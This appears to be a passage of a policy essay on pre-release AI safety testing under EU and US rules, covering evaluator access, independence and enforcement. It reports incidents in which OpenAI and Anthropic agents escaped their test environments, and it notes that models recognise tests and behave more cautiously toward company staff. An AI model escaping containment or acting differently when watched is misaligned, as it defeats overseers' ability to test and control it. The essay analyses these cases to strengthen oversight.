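The Code requires signatories to test a model themselves and to have qualified outside evaluators test it too. One of the two exceptions is for a developer who searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. That developer must then allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Its scores on simple benchmarks must all be no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error", and the developer must know of no other reason to expect more risk. If the two models are equally capable and the developer runs five independent benchmarks, the new model will score higher on at least one by chance about 97% of the time. Almost no equally safe model would therefore qualify without a margin, but a wide margin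 could let a more dangerous model qualify.

The Code limits this problem by requiring a wide safety margin when the comparison is uncertain. A reference model released after the chapter was published must also have gone through the full assessment. This makes it harder for small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, to add up.

People disagree about whether EU law requires outside testing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from the US public broadcaster NPR, describes it as a recommendation. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, calls it an obligation for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Act requires evaluation, but the commitment to use outside evaluators is in the voluntary Code of Practice. For companies that sign the Code, outside testing is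 therefore part of the standard route to compliance. A company that doesn't sign could try to persuade the Commission that its own testing was good enough.

### Who can stop a release in Europe

Signatories to the Code promise to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The developer makes that determination. It has to send its report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

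Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under *Article 92* of the Act (European Commission), the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the company hasn't provided enough information to check compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk.

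The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request mitigation if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission may also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the article sets a specific standard of evidence for mitigation but not for a recall, which is more drastic. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases".

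*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules adopted in July, gives the European Commission a faster power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. But a worrying test result isn't necessarily a breach, so the Commission might have to rely on its slower powers under Article 93 if a developer tests carefully, reports honestly and misses a danger that the Commission later finds.

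A signatory that cannot show the risk is acceptable should not release the model. If it does so anyway, the Commission has to build a case for intervention. When the evidence is inconclusive, the initial release decision therefore depends heavily on how honestly the developer judges its own doubts.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, which Virkkunen said covered how they used outside experts and how they monitored models after release. In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. The companies had filed incident reports, but according to ECO, the Commission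 still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

The dispute over those incidents is about when the Act applies, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during the companies' own testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. If the research exemption covers the incidents, the EU's rules on testing will have little force during companies' own testing, which is when the damage happened in these cases.

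### The White House accord and state rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions. They also promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. Company teams are supposed to fix the risks the assessors identify, and an independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings and the response.

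Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a model, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could commission months of testing and another a short document review, and both could say they had kept their promise.

State rules have so far focused on publication and auditing. New York's RAISE Act mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It does not require a state official to approve a model before release. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, but these aren't tied to releases, so a company could release several models between audits. An auditor could still find that the company had ignored its own test results, which might make the company more careful next time.

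In California, SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed allowing state-recognised private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. A buyer can learn from a certificate or register who checked a model, but not how often the checker's tests miss a hazard.

### What measurement guidance adds

Guidance on measurement could supply some of the precision that the laws lack. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the three qualities that the Code requires. It covers benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people, from design to documentation. Its suggestions are preliminary and do not set a standard that a test can pass or fail.

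Official bodies have made more progress on random error. NIST's AI 800-3 guidance addresses it, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 includes confidence intervals, but neither the guidance nor the intervals show how many dangerous models a test would miss.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. A regulator could apply the same check to a claim that a model is safe. For example, a model's failure at 50 hacking challenges may not support the much broader claim that it cannot break into a power station.

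Formal European standards are late. The AI Act also covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and standards committees are supposed to turn its requirements for these systems into technical detail. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, partly because the standards were not ready. Testing a tool that sorts job applications should be easier than testing whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon, because the tool has one task and its mistakes are easier to count. The delay suggests that detailed standards for the harder test could also take years.

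### How outside evaluators get time and access

Companies usually choose which outsiders test an unreleased model, and when. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. It reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days, according to NPR. SecureBio published these conditions under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. The standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An official at Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

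The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and SecureBio had a fifth of that. This doesn't prove a breach, because the figure is an example and an evaluator with a ready-made test may need less time. But a rushed evaluator is more likely to skip better elicitation than to skip a basic run, so losing time tends to lead to missed hazards. Evaluators must also have enough computing power, relevant information and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

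When the European Commission runs its own evaluations, its procedural rules allow it to ask for any level of access that a company gives its employees, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and source code. It can also tell the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the company to prepare the model for a particular test.

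Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings because models increasingly recognise tests. The argument is sound but limited, though Apollo would benefit from better access. An evaluator who can only send questions is unlikely to be able to tell a harmless model from one that behaves well because it suspects a test. Internal access gives the evaluator more to examine, but no one has shown that current tools reliably find hidden abilities.

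### Who chooses and pays them

An evaluator that depends on a company for its next project has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In disclosures to NPR's readers, METR acknowledged that access to unreleased models and free computing give it this incentive. It does not otherwise take payment from AI companies. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company employees, and it shares a building with others.

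In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access similar to an employee's. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies. If Accenture's evaluators find a serious problem, the finding could hurt sales that another part of the firm is trying to make. This doesn't mean the evaluators would hide the problem, but a reader couldn't easily tell if they did.

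One advantage of embedding evaluators in a company is that they can talk to its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million files may be no more useful than none. But in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards warn that auditors who share an office and a social life with staff may come to identify with them.

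When the European Commission appoints outside experts, it chooses them through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel. It has to consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer, or another developer, during at least the previous 12 months. It also considers shared owners, managers and staff. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission's rules for the scientific panel provide for its experts to be paid adequately under the Commission's own pay rules, so the developer does not control their income.

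Another proposal, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, would fund nonprofit evaluators with money from companies, governments and donors, so that none depends on a single source. This would reduce the pressure from any one company. Companies would provide a nearly final model at least a week before release, and the evaluator would commit to publishing the results at launch. But a week is short, and by the proposal's own account it is hard to verify that the released model is the one that was tested.

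### When an evaluator and a developer disagree

In one documented disagreement, METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted the company's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had already released the model, so the criticism could not delay it, but it could still help Anthropic or a regulator demand better evidence for the next release.

The Code requires a developer to explain in its report whether and how outside evaluations affected its release decision, and to attach any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If the developer and the evaluators disagree before release, the developer makes the decision, and the Code doesn't require the two sides to write down what they agree on and why they differ, as NASA does in a formal dissent.

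A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who test a model after its release and publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. It usually cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators would let them publish their findings, but the company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material. Krywko reports that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. An evaluator might still be unable to support an unfavourable finding if the evidence was proprietary.

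A developer and an outside evaluator could both report their results accurately and still disagree. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, varied who a model believed it was talking to while keeping the task the same. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. A developer's staff could therefore see slightly safer behaviour than an outsider running the same test. To find out whether this explains a disagreement, both would need to run the test with the same stated identity, a simple check that a rule on reproducibility could require.

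If the Commission is considering fining a developer, the developer gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind those findings. This gives the developer a fair chance to point out a faulty test. The procedure gives no equivalent role to an evaluator who thinks the Commission has been too lenient.

### Whether tests should have legal force

Supporters of binding gates point first to the power companies have over evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Holz notes in the journal article *Who checks what AI can do?* that outsiders could not have discovered or verified the recent escapes if the companies had not disclosed them. Under a voluntary system, companies can refuse access,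 and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. A legal duty would apply to them too, and would also protect a cautious company from losing business to a careless one.

Requiring a test by law does not make it accurate. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results get noisier as systems become more complex. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that many existing methods are unsuited to AI agents that act over long periods. If lawmakers write today's benchmarks into law, companies may have to keep passing them long after they stop measuring anything useful.

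A weak legal test can also protect the companies it is supposed to control. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites evidence that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An AI developer that passed a weak legal test could use the result to reassure customers and courts without having reduced the danger.

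Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that imperfect evaluations are still far better than making policy without evidence. This is a good argument for running and publishing tests, but a weaker one for letting a clean result authorise a release, because a policymaker who knows there is no evidence may be more careful than one who trusts a misleading pass.

The law could treat a flag and a clean result differently. Suppose 10% of new models are hazardous, and a test catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A flag raises the probability that a model is hazardous from 10% to about 85%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 5%. The flag might justify blocking a release even though the clean result doesn't justify allowing one. Developers would then have a reason to test badly to avoid flags, so such a law would also need rules on elicitation,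 testing time and outside access.

Some critics think that evaluations harm safety by putting the burden of proof on the wrong people. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post by a campaigner at the advocacy group ControlAI, argues that companies should have to show that their models are safe, but evaluations leave outsiders trying to show that the models are dangerous. Engineers were similarly left trying to show that the Challenger launch was dangerous. The criticism applies to any system in which a model is released unless someone finds a hazard. It applies less to the Code, under which the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable. But the developer also judges whether it has done so, which weakens the requirement considerably.

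Others would first establish who is competent to test AI models. Desai, who runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent review of their work. Her company would probably gain from such rules. Even so, a law that requires models to pass tests before release could be worse than no law if the evaluators are unqualified or compromised, and financial and cybersecurity auditors took decades to develop their standards.

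Accreditation would not fix invalid tests, and it could shrink a field that has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Strictly banning evaluators with past connections might exclude most of the people who know how to find a model's hidden abilities. Requiring evaluators to disclose those connections, along with the time and access they received, would exclude nobody and could start before an accreditation scheme exists. Both disclosures are already part of AEF-1, which is how outsiders learned that SecureBio had four days for its evaluation.
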